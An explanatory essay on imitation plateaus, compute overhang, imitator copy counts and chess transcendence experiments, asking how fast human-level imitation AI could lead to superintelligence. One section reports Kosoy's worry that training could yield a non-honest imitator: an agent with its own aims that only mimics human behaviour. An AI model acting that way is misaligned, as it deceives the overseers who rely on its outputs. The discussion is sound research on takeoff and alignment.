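# Whether a compute overhang would shorten the interval between human-level imitation-based AI and superintelligence

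## The question and the terms it turns on

An imitation plateau is a hypothetical stage in the development of artificial intelligence when systems that learned by copying people do most intellectual work about as well as a competent person. Businesses use these systems widely, but AI gets little or no stronger. People who take the idea seriously disagree about how long the stage could last. Much of the disagreement is about how much computing power would be available when the first of these systems arrived.

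Suppose a company trains a model on researchers' papers, code and working notes, and the model can then do a competent researcher's job. It does so by imitating researchers; nobody at the company knows how to build a machine that learns and discovers the way a researcher's brain does. How long would it then take to get to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual field? It might take decades, since an imitation of a researcher adds only one more researcher, or months, if the company can run a hundred thousand copies of the model, each thinking faster than a person, and set them all to work on AI.

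### Copying, reward and two kinds of compute

Imitation learning means training a system to reproduce recorded human behaviour. Language models are the main example. They learn by predicting the next piece of text, called a token, in a very large body of human writing. A token is about three quarters of an English word. A model trained this way learns to continue a half-finished proof as a mathematician would. A human-level imitator is a system that got its abilities mainly through imitation learning and does most intellectual work about as well as a competent person.

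In reinforcement learning, a system tries something without an example to copy, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform* sums up the approach as "guess & check". DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used it on R1, a model that works through problems step by step before it answers. An imitator is trained to match human performance, whereas a score for correct answers has no human level built into it. AI companies now commonly use both imitation and reinforcement learning on the same model, so the pure imitator is something of an idealisation.

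A model needs compute (computing power) at two stages. Training compute is used once, to make the model, and running compute is used again for every token. In an invented example, a company trains a model on 12,000 chips for three months, and the finished model needs ten chips to work at the pace of one person. When training ends, the same 12,000 chips can run 1,200 copies. Because training takes so much more compute than running one copy, a single training run could give the world a capability that nobody had before and let anyone with the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) run it many times over, according to a comment on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI.

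The number of copies differs from serial speed, which is how fast one copy thinks. If a person needs two hours to write a memo and a copy needs two minutes, the copy's serial speed is sixty times human. Sixty copies working at human speed also produce sixty memos in two hours, but each memo still takes two hours. The two are poor substitutes for each other in research, where people often need one result before they can design the next experiment.

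### The exchange that framed the question

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, proposed the idea of an imitation plateau in an online discussion, when OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 was the obvious point of reference. She suggested that imitation may be easier than learning from reward to act well in the world. If so, imitation could produce AI with close to human-level intelligence that still lacked important ingredients of general intelligence. Her technical reason was realizability, the condition that the learner can represent and run a hypothesis that matches its target. With enough compute, a learner might meet this condition when the target is a human mind, but it would not when the target is the world at large.

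An AI of this kind would not scale easily past human level. Kosoy allowed for some gains from running the copy faster than a person, removing noise from its behaviour, or having it simulate somebody on a good day. She still expected a period of widespread automation with little further growth in AI capability, lasting until somebody assembled the missing ingredients, perhaps with help from AI researchers. Superhuman AI might then follow very quickly.

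A critic answered that the situation resembled having uploads, human minds that run on computers, before anyone had built general AI directly. Uploads would not stay at human level for long, because their owners could amplify them. Amplification means getting better work from a system than it would produce unaided, by giving it more time, running more copies or dividing the task in an organised way. Distillation, which can follow, means training a model to give directly the answers that a slower or amplified system produced. The next round of amplification then starts from the distilled model. On this view, a roughly human-level system is good enough to start the process.

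Kosoy borrowed the word "sideload" from the novelist Greg Egan for a mind copied from its behaviour. She doubted the distillation step, in which a learner is trained to imitate an amplified group of sideloads. Such a group is more complicated than one person, and perhaps too complicated for the learner to imitate. The owners could give the learner more compute, but then they would gain nothing over running the original copies faster. Distillation works in easier cases. Hoogland reported that a small distilled version of R1, with 7 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on several hard mathematics benchmarks. But Kosoy's doubt was about whole organisations of copies, and that result concerns one model's skill at problems with checkable answers.

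The critic then argued that the difficulty lay in the data rather than the learning algorithm. Human writing mostly records conclusions and rarely includes the slow, deliberate steps behind them, so a model has to infer those steps. A stream-of-consciousness dataset would record both, and the critic guessed that current methods could learn every faculty general intelligence needs from such text. No one could yet produce enough of it, but competent imitators would be able to.

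Kosoy saw no strong argument that this approach leads to superintelligence. A given stream of thought may be impossible to speed up without a proportional increase in compute, while a completely different algorithm would produce a far better stream. She also pointed out that an imitator cannot tell which features of a train of thought move it towards the goal and which are only one of several ways to phrase the same idea. It therefore has to learn to reproduce them all, which may be much harder than reaching the goal.

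The critic then narrowed the claim, making computing power central. Written-out thought only had to bring imitators to the level of capable people. Superintelligence would follow from a great many capable, fast researchers advancing technology, including machine learning. The plateau would be stable only if nobody could run the imitators faster than humans and the imitators remained less effective than very clever humans. Otherwise research would speed up and the plateau would end. The critic concluded that an imitation plateau depends on the absence of a compute overhang (available computing power well beyond what a newly built AI needs), not on whether machine learning had missed some ingredient of human intelligence.

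Kosoy agreed that the plateau could be rather short and that the overhang was the major factor, but replied that the critic had wrongly treated the overhang and the missing ingredients as separate. The missing ingredients help determine the overhang, because how much compute is "more than enough" depends on what an algorithm needs to reach superintelligence. An algorithm that has captured all the ingredients may need so little that the world's existing data centres hold a vast surplus, while one that only copies may need far more than they can supply, leaving no surplus. Using sideloads to speed up research might still take years, whereas an AI with its own general learning ability could produce the classic sudden takeoff.

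Kosoy later gave a reason to doubt that there would be a long plateau. Training usually takes much more compute than running, so she expected that the first human-level imitators would probably already work considerably faster than people. She thought it would take some time to get from the first prototype to a serious project for accelerating research, but probably not much longer than deploying automation across the economy. The critic agreed and offered the compute needed to run GPT-3 as a guide to what a sideload would need, which was the only empirical evidence in a discussion otherwise based on theory and analogy. Kosoy replied that suitable data might be in short supply.

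The two ended closer together than they began. Both thought that spare compute would shorten the plateau, but they still disagreed about how much a fast copy of a person could help find an algorithm better than a copy.

### Where "overhang" comes from, and its two meanings

The term "overhang" predates language models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used "hardware overhang" in *Hard Takeoff*, an essay from his debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* dates to late 2008. He compared processors that tick two billion times a second with neurons that fire perhaps a hundred times a second. He argued that hardware had advanced far beyond theory and that people owned very fast computers they did not know how to use for thinking, so whoever got AI right would set off a sudden jolt. The twenty-million-to-one ratio between his figures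 is not a ratio of thinking speeds. One reader objected in a comment on the essay that the brain relies on massive parallelism, so comparing clock rates leaves out most of what it computes.

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, stated the idea more carefully. They started from a common forecast that cheap hardware will soon exceed the brain's processing power, that the software will follow within about two decades, and that human-level AI will therefore arrive before 2060. *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg's account of their conference talk, concentrates on the weak second step, the claim about software. Computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not made a comparable leap. Perhaps progress depends on rare insights that arrive one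 after another. In that case, he noted, 10,000 people working for one year likely cannot achieve more than 1,000 people working for ten.

What happens after the first human-level AI depends on whether hardware or software arrives last. If hardware is the constraint, the first human-level AI will run on a machine near the limit of what its makers can afford. They will have little left over for more copies, and growth can go only as fast as new hardware. If software is the constraint, hardware will already have improved well past the necessary level, and the makers can immediately run many copies, faster ones or bigger ones. Sandberg concluded that an early arrival should be gradual and a late one sharp, and that it is hard to argue coherently for one that is both late and smooth. The following year, *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) quoted a speaker who made the same point, that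 each year the algorithm remains unsolved adds to the hardware surplus.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom carried the argument to a wider audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of his chapter on the speed of takeoff, he modelled the rate of change in a system's intelligence as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

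Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The rate of improvement is optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Hardware could have low recalcitrance, because a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more machines. In these terms, the imitation plateau is a stage of high recalcitrance, and spare compute counters it by adding a great deal of optimization power.

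Any argument from overhang has to answer an objection raised by a participant in the reading group. If hardware is cheap and useful, a project will surely have bought plenty of it before reaching human level, leaving no unused reserve. Another participant replied that the ability to use hardware might itself arrive in a jump, but admitted that somebody would then have to explain the jump. For imitators, a partial answer is that training a system takes much more compute than running it. A company may use every chip it owns for the training run and still have a large surplus when the run ends.

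That surplus is only one of the things writers mean by an overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines the term as a situation in which there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems when the software arrives. Applied to the plateau, the definition describes spare compute for running imitators. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025) uses the same idea without the plateau. It argues that soon after AI can fully automate AI research, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones.

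The forum wiki entry *Computing Overhang* instead emphasizes new algorithms that use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did. Yudkowsky's jolt also fits this sense of the term. On the plateau, an overhang in this sense is spare compute for a later algorithm that supplies whatever imitation left out.

The two surpluses can differ enormously, even in the same year and the same data centre. Suppose the data centre has a million chips and an imitator needs ten to keep pace with a person. There is then room for 100,000 imitators. A later algorithm might reach superintelligence on a thousand chips, which would mean a thousandfold surplus, or it might need a hundred million, which would mean a shortage. We can't infer which from the number of imitators. This distinction makes Kosoy's rejoinder easier to follow. Her critic had shown that there might be plenty of compute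 for running copies, but she was asking how much there would be for surpassing them.

### The interval as a sum

The interval between the first human-level imitator and superintelligence is P + Q. P is the time on the plateau, which ends when somebody finds a better algorithm, and Q is the time from that algorithm to superintelligence.

More compute for running imitators mainly shortens P. Suppose human researchers alone would need ten years to find the better algorithm, and Q is one year. If imitators make research five times as fast, P falls to two years and the interval to three. If they make it fifty times as fast, P falls to about ten weeks and the interval to a little over fourteen months, most of which is Q. Beyond that, adding imitators hardly shortens the interval unless they also shorten Q. Q depends heavily on how much compute is already available when the better algorithm is found.

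A long P also tends to go with a short Q. By Sandberg's reasoning, the longer an insight takes to arrive, the more hardware accumulates in the meantime. If available compute doubled every two years, a ten-year plateau would give the new algorithm 32 times as much as it would have had at the start. People who had grown used to a decade of steady, human-level AI could then have very little time to react when the plateau ended. On Bostrom's scale, as *Superintelligence 6* reports it, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. This case would be moderate or slow if measured from the first imitator, but it could be fast if measured from the better algorithm.

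People on both sides of the debate have proposed conditions under which P would run to years:

- Imitators are costly to run, so that there are few of them and none works much faster than a person.
- Amplification is hard, and many competent copies together do not add up to much more than one.
- Data is scarce. There may be enough text to imitate an average office worker and too little to imitate a good AI researcher.
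- Imitators can only do short stretches of coherent work, while AI research needs long ones. The usual measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.
- Imitation captures what a person can do at one moment and misses continual learning, the lasting acquisition of new concepts and skills during use, as people manage on the job.

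## How imitation could reach human level and then stop

Kosoy's argument for an imitation plateau depends on realizability. A toy example shows how that condition helps a learner and what happens without it.

### Copying a mind without learning the world

Suppose a learner has to predict each day whether a lamp will be on or off. It starts with 1,024 candidate rules and goes with the majority of those that have never been wrong. Whenever the learner makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining rules were wrong too, and it discards them. If the true rule is on the list, the problem is called realizable, and the learner makes at most ten mistakes however long it runs, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves only one rule.

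If the lamp follows the ups and downs of a stock market, which no rule on the list describes, every rule eventually fails and the guarantee no longer holds. A practical learner shifts weight between rules instead of eliminating them, so it always has some answer. But it may come to rely on a rule that happened to do well for a while, and keep relying on it after it stops working.

As with the market, a computer can't hold and run a complete model of the world, because it is a small part of the world. Extra hardware doesn't change that. People can't hold a complete model either, so they use rough ones, notice when one fails, and think of another. The builders of Kosoy's imitator have not worked out how people do this.

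A person is far easier to model, though. A trader might predict the lamp fairly well by repeating yesterday's answer until it has failed three days running, then betting the other way for a week. That habit could easily be one of the 1,024 rules, although the market is not. If the learner tries to predict the trader's guesses instead of the lamp, it makes at most ten mistakes about him. After that, it predicts the lamp exactly as well as he does, using a method that works on a market it could never have modelled. Kosoy's mechanism is the same, with a human mind in place of the trader and the world in place of the lamp.

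In this example, progress stops once the copy matches the trader, because training has no error left to correct. More compute or a longer record of his guesses adds nothing. A better habit may exist, but training on his guesses does not reward the learner for finding it, and the learner's own method has already failed on the lamp.

Kosoy supposed that a learner might imitate people well enough in practice without copying a brain exactly, which would take a very large amount of computation. In a later discussion, she judged that the neural networks then in use were too small to contain a brain, though they were getting closer.

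The gains that Kosoy allowed for, such as less noise, can still be large. Suppose a researcher gets each step of an argument right 95% of the time. They would then get a ten-step argument right 60% of the time. A copy that made half as many slips would get it right 78% of the time, and one that made no slips would always get it right. If the copy also worked faster and always performed as well as the researcher does on a good day, it would be a very reliable researcher, but these gains would not enable it to make an argument that the original researcher would not have known how to make.

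### The table of recorded answers

Another participant in Kosoy's discussion gave a simpler reason for a ceiling, comparing a language model to a giant table of prerecorded human answers that blends neighbouring entries when a question falls between them. Such a table can produce intelligent work that resembles what people have already done, but it can't rise above human intelligence because it contains no superhuman answers. A common version of this argument puts the ceiling at the smartest person who contributed text, according to AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a newsletter essay written to refute it.

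The table should fail on a question unlike anything on record, because it has no nearby answers to blend, but under Kosoy's mechanism a copied mind would think the question over as a person would. AI research consists largely of such questions. If imitation worked like the table, it would probably stop short of a competent researcher's ability, and there would be no human-level imitators to speed up research.

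The chess experiments below show that a blend of human answers can beat the answers that went into it, so another assumption of the table argument is false.

### Predicting a writer can be harder than writing

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, gave another argument against the ceiling. He pointed out that the training task of OpenAI's GPT models does not get easier at human level. Suppose somebody writes a list in which each line gives a product and then its two prime factors. To write a line, she picks 83 and 97 and multiplies them. A model that reads from left to right gets 8,051 first and has to factor it to predict what comes next. With large primes, factoring the product is hopeless for the model, even though multiplying them is still easy for the writer.

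More ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. A scientist writing a paper only has to record how the experiment turned out, whereas a model predicting the results section would have to foresee it. An essayist may polish a paragraph for days, but the model has to predict each word in a single pass through its layers.

Yudkowsky's most telling example is human error. A person can make a mistake just by being careless or ignorant, but an observer who wants to predict which mistake he will make has to know what he believes and where he tends to slip. Yudkowsky imagined such an observer as an actress who plays the person, errors included, but is less error-prone than her character. In an older passage, which the LessWrong contributor Eli copied into his reading notes, Yudkowsky similarly argued that it is harder to build a program whose games a scholar would mistake for those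 of the Go master Shuusaku than to build one that beats him.

Yudkowsky concluded that GPTs train on a task harder than being a human, but his readers disputed this. One reviewer objected that being a human, like predicting text, has no fixed difficulty, since cleverer people do better at it. Another commenter wanted to set a performance threshold for each task before comparing them. Predicting what one's own eyes will see, well enough to function as a typical person, is clearly easier than predicting the next word on the internet almost perfectly. But if we require less accuracy in predicting the next word, that task may become the easier one. Even some of the critics accepted a narrower claim, that the prediction objective goes on rewarding improvement after a model has reached human ability.

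Kosoy's learner could be under constant pressure to predict better and still lack the means to do so, just as no amount of training on lists of primes will teach a network to factor thousand-digit numbers. So Yudkowsky's argument refutes the claim that a ceiling follows from the training task, but the learner's own limitations could still impose one.

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested the actress idea directly in *Playing Dumb*, using Maia-2, a chess network that predicts the move a player of a given rating would make. They chose positions in which the network blunders when set to play like a weak player and plays the best move when set to play like a strong one. They then trained simple classifiers to read 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal states. The classifiers were right about 96% of the time at every skill level. The network's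 internal states encoded a threat even when it played a move that ignored it.

They also retrained only the last layer, which turns the internal state into a move. In the lowest skill band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. This is good evidence that an imitator can contain knowledge that its output doesn't show. It isn't evidence of knowledge beyond the demonstrators', because the network had also learned from strong players, and the retraining target in each position was a move it already found when imitating them.

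How much a model can learn from prediction also depends on whom it predicts. *Chessformer* (2026) divides the errors of a human-move predictor into those a better model could avoid and those that come from randomness in the players. Weak players' moves were mostly random in this sense, and making the model bigger improved its predictions several times more for strong players than for weak ones. By analogy, a language model may soon learn all it can from casual chat, and any push beyond human level would have to come mainly from predicting expert work.

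### A chess model that outplays its teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) give the clearest demonstration that imitation can beat its sources in *Transcendence*. They made three training sets from about a billion human games on the chess site Lichess, leaving out games by players rated above 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. They trained a 50-million-parameter network on each set to predict the next character in a game's written record. They did not give the networks the board position, the rules or the players' ratings. To rate the networks, they had each one play 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three strengths, and counted a game as lost if the network failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

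The networks trained only on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500, so the first outplayed everyone it had learned from by roughly 500 points. This is a large margin, because a player rated 400 points above an opponent on the Elo scale used in chess scores about 91% of the available points in their games.

The model outplayed the people it imitated only at low temperature. Temperature is a setting that controls how a model chooses among its predictions. At temperature 1, the model plays each move with the probability it predicts for a human. Near zero, it always plays the move with the highest predicted probability, which works like a vote among the players it learned from. Suppose three players face the same position, and each finds the good move 40% of the time and otherwise makes a blunder that the other two don't. A model of all three gives the good move a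 probability of 40% and each blunder 20%. It finds the good move as often as they do at temperature 1, and every time near zero.

Zhang and colleagues proved that in their setting low temperature is necessary. They assumed that each of k demonstrators is equally likely to have supplied the answer in any position. A perfect imitator at temperature 1 then earns the average of their rewards, and an average can't exceed its largest member:

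model's reward = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) ÷ k ≤ the best demonstrator's reward

The vote also works only if the players make different errors. If all three players in the example favoured the same blunder, it would have a probability of 60%. At low temperature the model would then play it every time, and so play worse than any of the three.

That may be why the third network failed. It was trained on players rated up to 1500 and did not get past 1500 at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues suggested that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the gap between 1500 and 2000 is not just random mistakes. Players at 1500 share misunderstandings, and a vote preserves those. Consistent with this, the moves in the 1500 set were less varied than those in the other two. The researchers could only measure variety in positions that occur more than a hundred times,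 which excludes most of the middle game, so their explanation is plausible but not established. The network was also small and was not given the board position, so it may have been near its own limit.

Low temperature raised the 1000 network's chance of winning by about two percentage points in an average position and by more than five in some. This unevenness fits players who usually move sensibly but occasionally make a game-losing mistake. Zhang and colleagues warned readers who might cite them in debates about superintelligence that they had shown only that a model can remove experts' errors, not that it can find solutions an expert could not.

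A larger project from 2026 suggests that little is left to gain this way when the demonstrators are strong. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, trained a network of 210 million parameters on 1.07 billion games in which both players were rated at least 1800. The network, which always plays the legal move it rates most likely, reached 1837 against Stockfish. That rating is on the engine's own scale, so it can't be compared with the players' Lichess ratings. Badanin then continued the training on games by players rated at least 2200. Raising the minimum rating by 400 points brought the network to 1890 on the same Stockfish scale, a gain of 53. He also made fourteen versions that each imitate one of the world's top players, and none was stronger than the model they started from.

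Network size doesn't seem to be the obstacle. Badanin cites another network of similar size, 270 million parameters, which learned from Stockfish's evaluations of moves instead of human games. It is rated 2895 on Lichess, also without searching ahead. The two rating scales differ, though probably by much less than a thousand points. So a network of this kind can play far better when it learns from a superhuman teacher. A likely reason it doesn't reach that strength from grandmasters' games is that grandmasters calculate to find their moves, and the game records contain only the moves. This is a small-scale example of the worry behind the imitation plateau, because the network has copied the results of a skill while acquiring only part of the skill.

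### Removing error and exceeding the source

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) distinguishes several grades of beating the human demonstrators. In the lowest, the machine makes smaller errors than people do on average. In a stronger grade, it does better overall than the best single person. In the highest, it beats, on each question, whoever is best at that question. Averaging out noise and combining specialists can achieve the lower grades, but the highest requires something more, such as finding a pattern in the data that nobody has noticed.

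In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how a model can outperform the sources it learns from. They invented thousands of facts about fictional people and places, created simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and were wrong about the rest, and trained language models on the experts' writing.

When the experts' errors were independent, voting worked very well. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model got more than 80% right at low temperature, but did only about as well as a single expert at temperature 1. When each expert had a speciality, the model answered almost everything correctly, even though no expert knew more than 1% of the facts. Abreu and colleagues needed many experts who wrote mostly about what they knew to get this result. If experts who didn't know a fact had written about it as much as those who did, the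 model could not have distinguished between them.

In both cases somebody already knew the answer, but Abreu and colleagues also tested the model on questions that no single expert could answer. For example, one expert might know who runs a company and another where that person was born, and the model has to say where the head of the company was born. It answered 34% of these questions correctly, against 20% for a method that guesses from which names tend to occur together. When allowed to write down the intermediate step, it answered over 60% correctly.

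In that case, the imitator answered questions that none of its sources could. But the answers were implied by facts already in the training text, and Abreu and colleagues acknowledged that their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills. Some scientific advances come from combining two known results, so a model that has read every paper in a field might still find valuable combinations that no one person has read enough to see. If so, even an imitator that had plateaued would be superhuman in breadth.

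Cunningham considered how an imitator might exceed human level. Suppose the training data include many astronomical observations with a cycle in them that no astronomer has recognised. If we ask the model where Venus will be on a given date, it should answer as an astronomer would, and get it wrong. If we instead give it the opening words of an observation report for that date, it should predict the position someone will record, and may get it right, because that position depends on where Venus is and not on what astronomers believe. This is Yudkowsky's argument with a suggested way to extract the extra knowledge. But the example is hypothetical, and Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model that beat people in this way.

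By assumption, no researcher in the training data knew the better algorithm that would end the plateau. If the whole field has missed the idea, its members share the same error, and a vote among copies of them would repeat it. Imitation may produce a researcher who is steadier and better read than any living one, but that researcher would still have to discover the algorithm the way people do, by working on the problem.

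### Whether training would produce an honest copy

The argument so far relies on the assumption that a network trained to imitate people ends up containing something like a copy of a person. Kosoy herself later gave a reason to doubt this.

Her argument starts from the assumption that large networks behave roughly as if they gave each hypothesis they have enough compute to run a starting weight of 2 to the power −L, where L is the length of its description in bits. A hypothesis whose description is 20 bits longer starts with about a millionth of the weight. A brain takes a very long description. But evolution and circumstance shaped brains, and a reasoner that understood that history could work out many of their features instead of having them spelled out. Such a reasoner might have a much shorter description than the brain it predicts, in which case training would favour it over a faithful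 copy of the brain. The network would then contain a different kind of mind, one that reasons better than the training process that produced it. It would work out what a person would do and do that. Kosoy expected it to be an agent with aims of its own.

One researcher replied that existing language models look like the opposite case. It is easier to get them to solve a problem by having them imitate a human problem-solver than by writing a text they can continue only by solving it. So their problem-solving ability seems to come from imitation, rather than the reverse. He thought even odds were a reasonable starting point for how more powerful systems would turn out, and that each stronger model that still works by imitation was weak evidence for a later transition.

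Another participant thought a hypothesis's weight depends more on how long it takes to run than on the length of its description, because many methods with short descriptions predict well by using a lot of computation, and few of them run quickly. A third answered that ordinary training penalises complexity but not running time, as long as the computation fits into the network. No experiment has settled which of them is right about large networks. Maia-2 shows that a network can leave some of its knowledge unused while it imitates a weak player, but it is not evidence about whether a network would come to reason better than everyone it learned from.

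If Kosoy's doubt is correct, the plateau she describes might not occur. The first system to pass for a competent researcher might already be more capable than one, and its owners might elicit the extra capability with a modest change in training, without any new algorithm. She expected systems to stop being honest imitators before AI succeeds at any task that takes reasoning as sophisticated as inferring the properties of human brains from the wider world. She could not turn that into a concrete milestone, though she found it plausible that the language models of the time had not reached it. But some biologists and psychologists do such reasoning as part of their work. A system able to do most intellectual work about as well as a competent person would have to do their work too, and by her criterion it might then no longer be an honest imitator.

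## How many imitators the available compute could run, and how fast

If training produces an honest human-level imitator, the company that made it can run as many copies as its chips allow. Kosoy's critic expected those copies to end the plateau, so it matters how many there would be and how fast each would think. Published estimates of the number range from under ten thousand to several billion, mostly because people make different assumptions about how much compute one imitator would need.

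### Three tokens out for every token in

A model with N weights uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition to process a token, so running it takes about 2N operations per token. Training takes about three times as many. The model first processes the token as it would in ordinary use. The training program then works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as many operations as the first pass. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations.

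When training ends, the same chips can perform another 6ND operations in the same length of time. If the company uses them to run the model, it gets

6ND ÷ 2N = 3D tokens

The number of imitators a company could run on the computing power it used for training depends only on how much text went into training and how long training took. The model's size doesn't affect the number. A model with ten times as many weights needs ten times the computing power to run, but training it on the same text in the same time also takes ten times the computing power, which the company still has afterwards.

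Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. If a cluster takes 90 days to train on that much text, and generating a token takes a third of the compute of training on one, the cluster can produce 45 trillion tokens in the next 90 days, or 5.8 million a second. If a person thinks at ten tokens a second, the cluster could run about 580,000 copies of the model at human speed.

A pseudonymous forum contributor, devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, started from the chips and got a larger number. One H100, the Nvidia chip that the industry uses as a yardstick, can generate about 2,000 tokens a second from the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, and Meta's training cluster had about 24,000 such chips. At 40 tokens a second each, that makes 1.2 million copies. (The essay prints 1.6 million, which is the answer for 30 tokens a second.)

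There are twice as many copies here as in the first calculation, and each runs four times as fast, because Meta's cluster was far bigger than this model needed. At 48 million tokens a second, the cluster would produce 45 trillion tokens in about eleven days, so by the 3D rule it could also have trained the model in that time. Meta was also training a version with 400 billion weights, and the same chips would run only about 210,000 copies of it at 40 tokens a second each.

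Developers usually train larger models on more text, so the number of copies they could run grows with model size. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens of training text per weight. Tom Davidson, who studied the speed of AI takeoff for the funder Open Philanthropy, built a spreadsheet on this rule. In it, a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly the scale of GPT-4, leaves enough compute to run 424,000 copies at ten tokens a second each. With a hundred times more training compute, the model is ten times bigger and the number of copies rises to 4.2 million. Another hundredfold increase in training compute raises the number to 42 million.

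Davidson also raised the estimate of training compute by half to allow for tasks that play out over a longer stretch of text. This adjustment doesn't change the compute needed to run the model. If imitating a researcher requires training on long stretches of work, the first human-level imitator will probably arrive later, but its owners will have more spare compute when it does.

A small training run leaves few chips free in the training cluster, but most of the world's chips are then elsewhere, and the company can try to buy or rent them. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* uses this to estimate the minimum number of copies the whole world could run. The number is lowest when a single training run uses all the compute that the world would give to running the model, because the model is then as large as it can be and each copy needs the most compute. The paper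 assumes a year of training on a quarter of the world's AI chips at the time of GPT-4, and estimates at least 23 million tokens a second, enough for about 500,000 copies at 50 tokens a second or 2.3 million at ten. It describes a quarter as probably too high, because many chips lack the memory for such a large model.

### What a person's thinking comes to in tokens

Ten tokens a second is a generous allowance for a person. An average typist types 52 words a minute (1.2 tokens a second), and an average reader reads 238 (5.3 tokens a second). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, estimated inner monologue at 100 tokens a minute, and at that rate the same compute could run 3.5 million copies instead of 580,000. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI progress, used 380 words a minute for thinking, which is 8.4 tokens a second, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour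 working day.

But a model's token may not achieve as much as a person's. Someone can sense that a proof is going wrong before they can say why, while a model may have to write out several attempts to find the mistake. So Epoch AI also looked at how many tokens models use on software tasks. The tasks came from METR, which measures what AI can do on its own and had timed people doing them. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 30,000 tokens an hour, so the model used between 3 and 33 tokens for each of the person's. Ten to one is a reasonable middle value, and it reduces the estimate from 580,000 copies to 58,000.

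Chips also work less efficiently when they run a model than when they train it. In training, a chip can process a lot of known text at once and might reach 40% of its rated speed. Epoch AI assumed between 5% and 30% for running models. At 10%, the cluster runs about 14,000 copies, a quarter as many as the 3D rule implies.

Long projects make this worse, because a copy has to consult everything it has read and written so far each time it produces a token. In one set of eight-hour runs on AI research problems, software agents wrote about half a million tokens and read 29 million. They wrote about twice as much as a person thinks in that time and read more than a hundred times as much. Each run still cost about $123, against $1,855 for a human expert. If long contexts slow the chips from 10% of their rated speed to 5%, they could run about 7,000 copies.

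Unlike people, the copies can work around the clock, so 7,000 of them could work as many hours as about 22,000 people on eight-hour days. Epoch AI estimated that the leading AI companies had a combined staff of around 10,000 in 2025, not all of them researchers. So even after an eightyfold cut, one training cluster could supply about twice as much labour as these companies employ. After a further tenfold cut, it would supply less than they employ.

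### GPT-3 and the brain as guides to cost

The critic uses GPT-3 to estimate how much compute a sideload would need to run. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, so each token takes 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations. OpenAI used about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train it. That much compute could generate almost 900 billion tokens, three times the 300 billion it was trained on, as the 3D rule predicts. A thinker running at ten tokens a second would use about 315 million tokens a year, so GPT-3's training compute would be enough for about 2,800 thinker-years.

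Estimates based on the brain imply far fewer imitators. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software. At that rate, GPT-3's training compute would run one brain for about 10 years. The two compute requirements differ by a factor of nearly 300, and Carlsmith's figure is very uncertain. His estimate from the brain's mechanisms ranged from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the same compute could run one brain for anywhere from about a thousand years down to five weeks.

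GPT-3 could not do a competent person's job, so the critic was guessing that a far better model would need about as much compute per token. That guess has held up well so far. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 uses between 50 and 300 billion weights for each token, and GPT-3's 175 billion is in the middle of that range. GPT-5 is far more capable, but partly because it writes at length before it answers. An estimate based on GPT-3's compute per token leaves out the extra tokens this adds to each task.

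Carlsmith's figure for the brain is harder to apply to an imitator. A model that only has to reproduce what people write might need less computation than a brain, since it doesn't have to control walking or digestion. But it might need far more if it has to reproduce by brute force what the brain does with an efficient algorithm. The figure is probably a better guide to a later algorithm that works as the brain does. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, thinks such an algorithm could run on a single graphics chip.

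### Counts for real companies

In October 2025, Epoch AI applied its token rates to OpenAI. It estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s for running models, enough to generate between 10 and 100 trillion GPT-5 tokens a day. It then checked this range against actual use. About 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, plus another 25% for API use, comes to 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI's final estimate was 19 trillion.

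At 240,000 tokens per person per working day, that equals the output of 80 million people. At the rate from METR's tasks, it equals the output of 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. This estimate counts only work GPT-5 could already do, so it does not mean OpenAI could have replaced 7 million employees.

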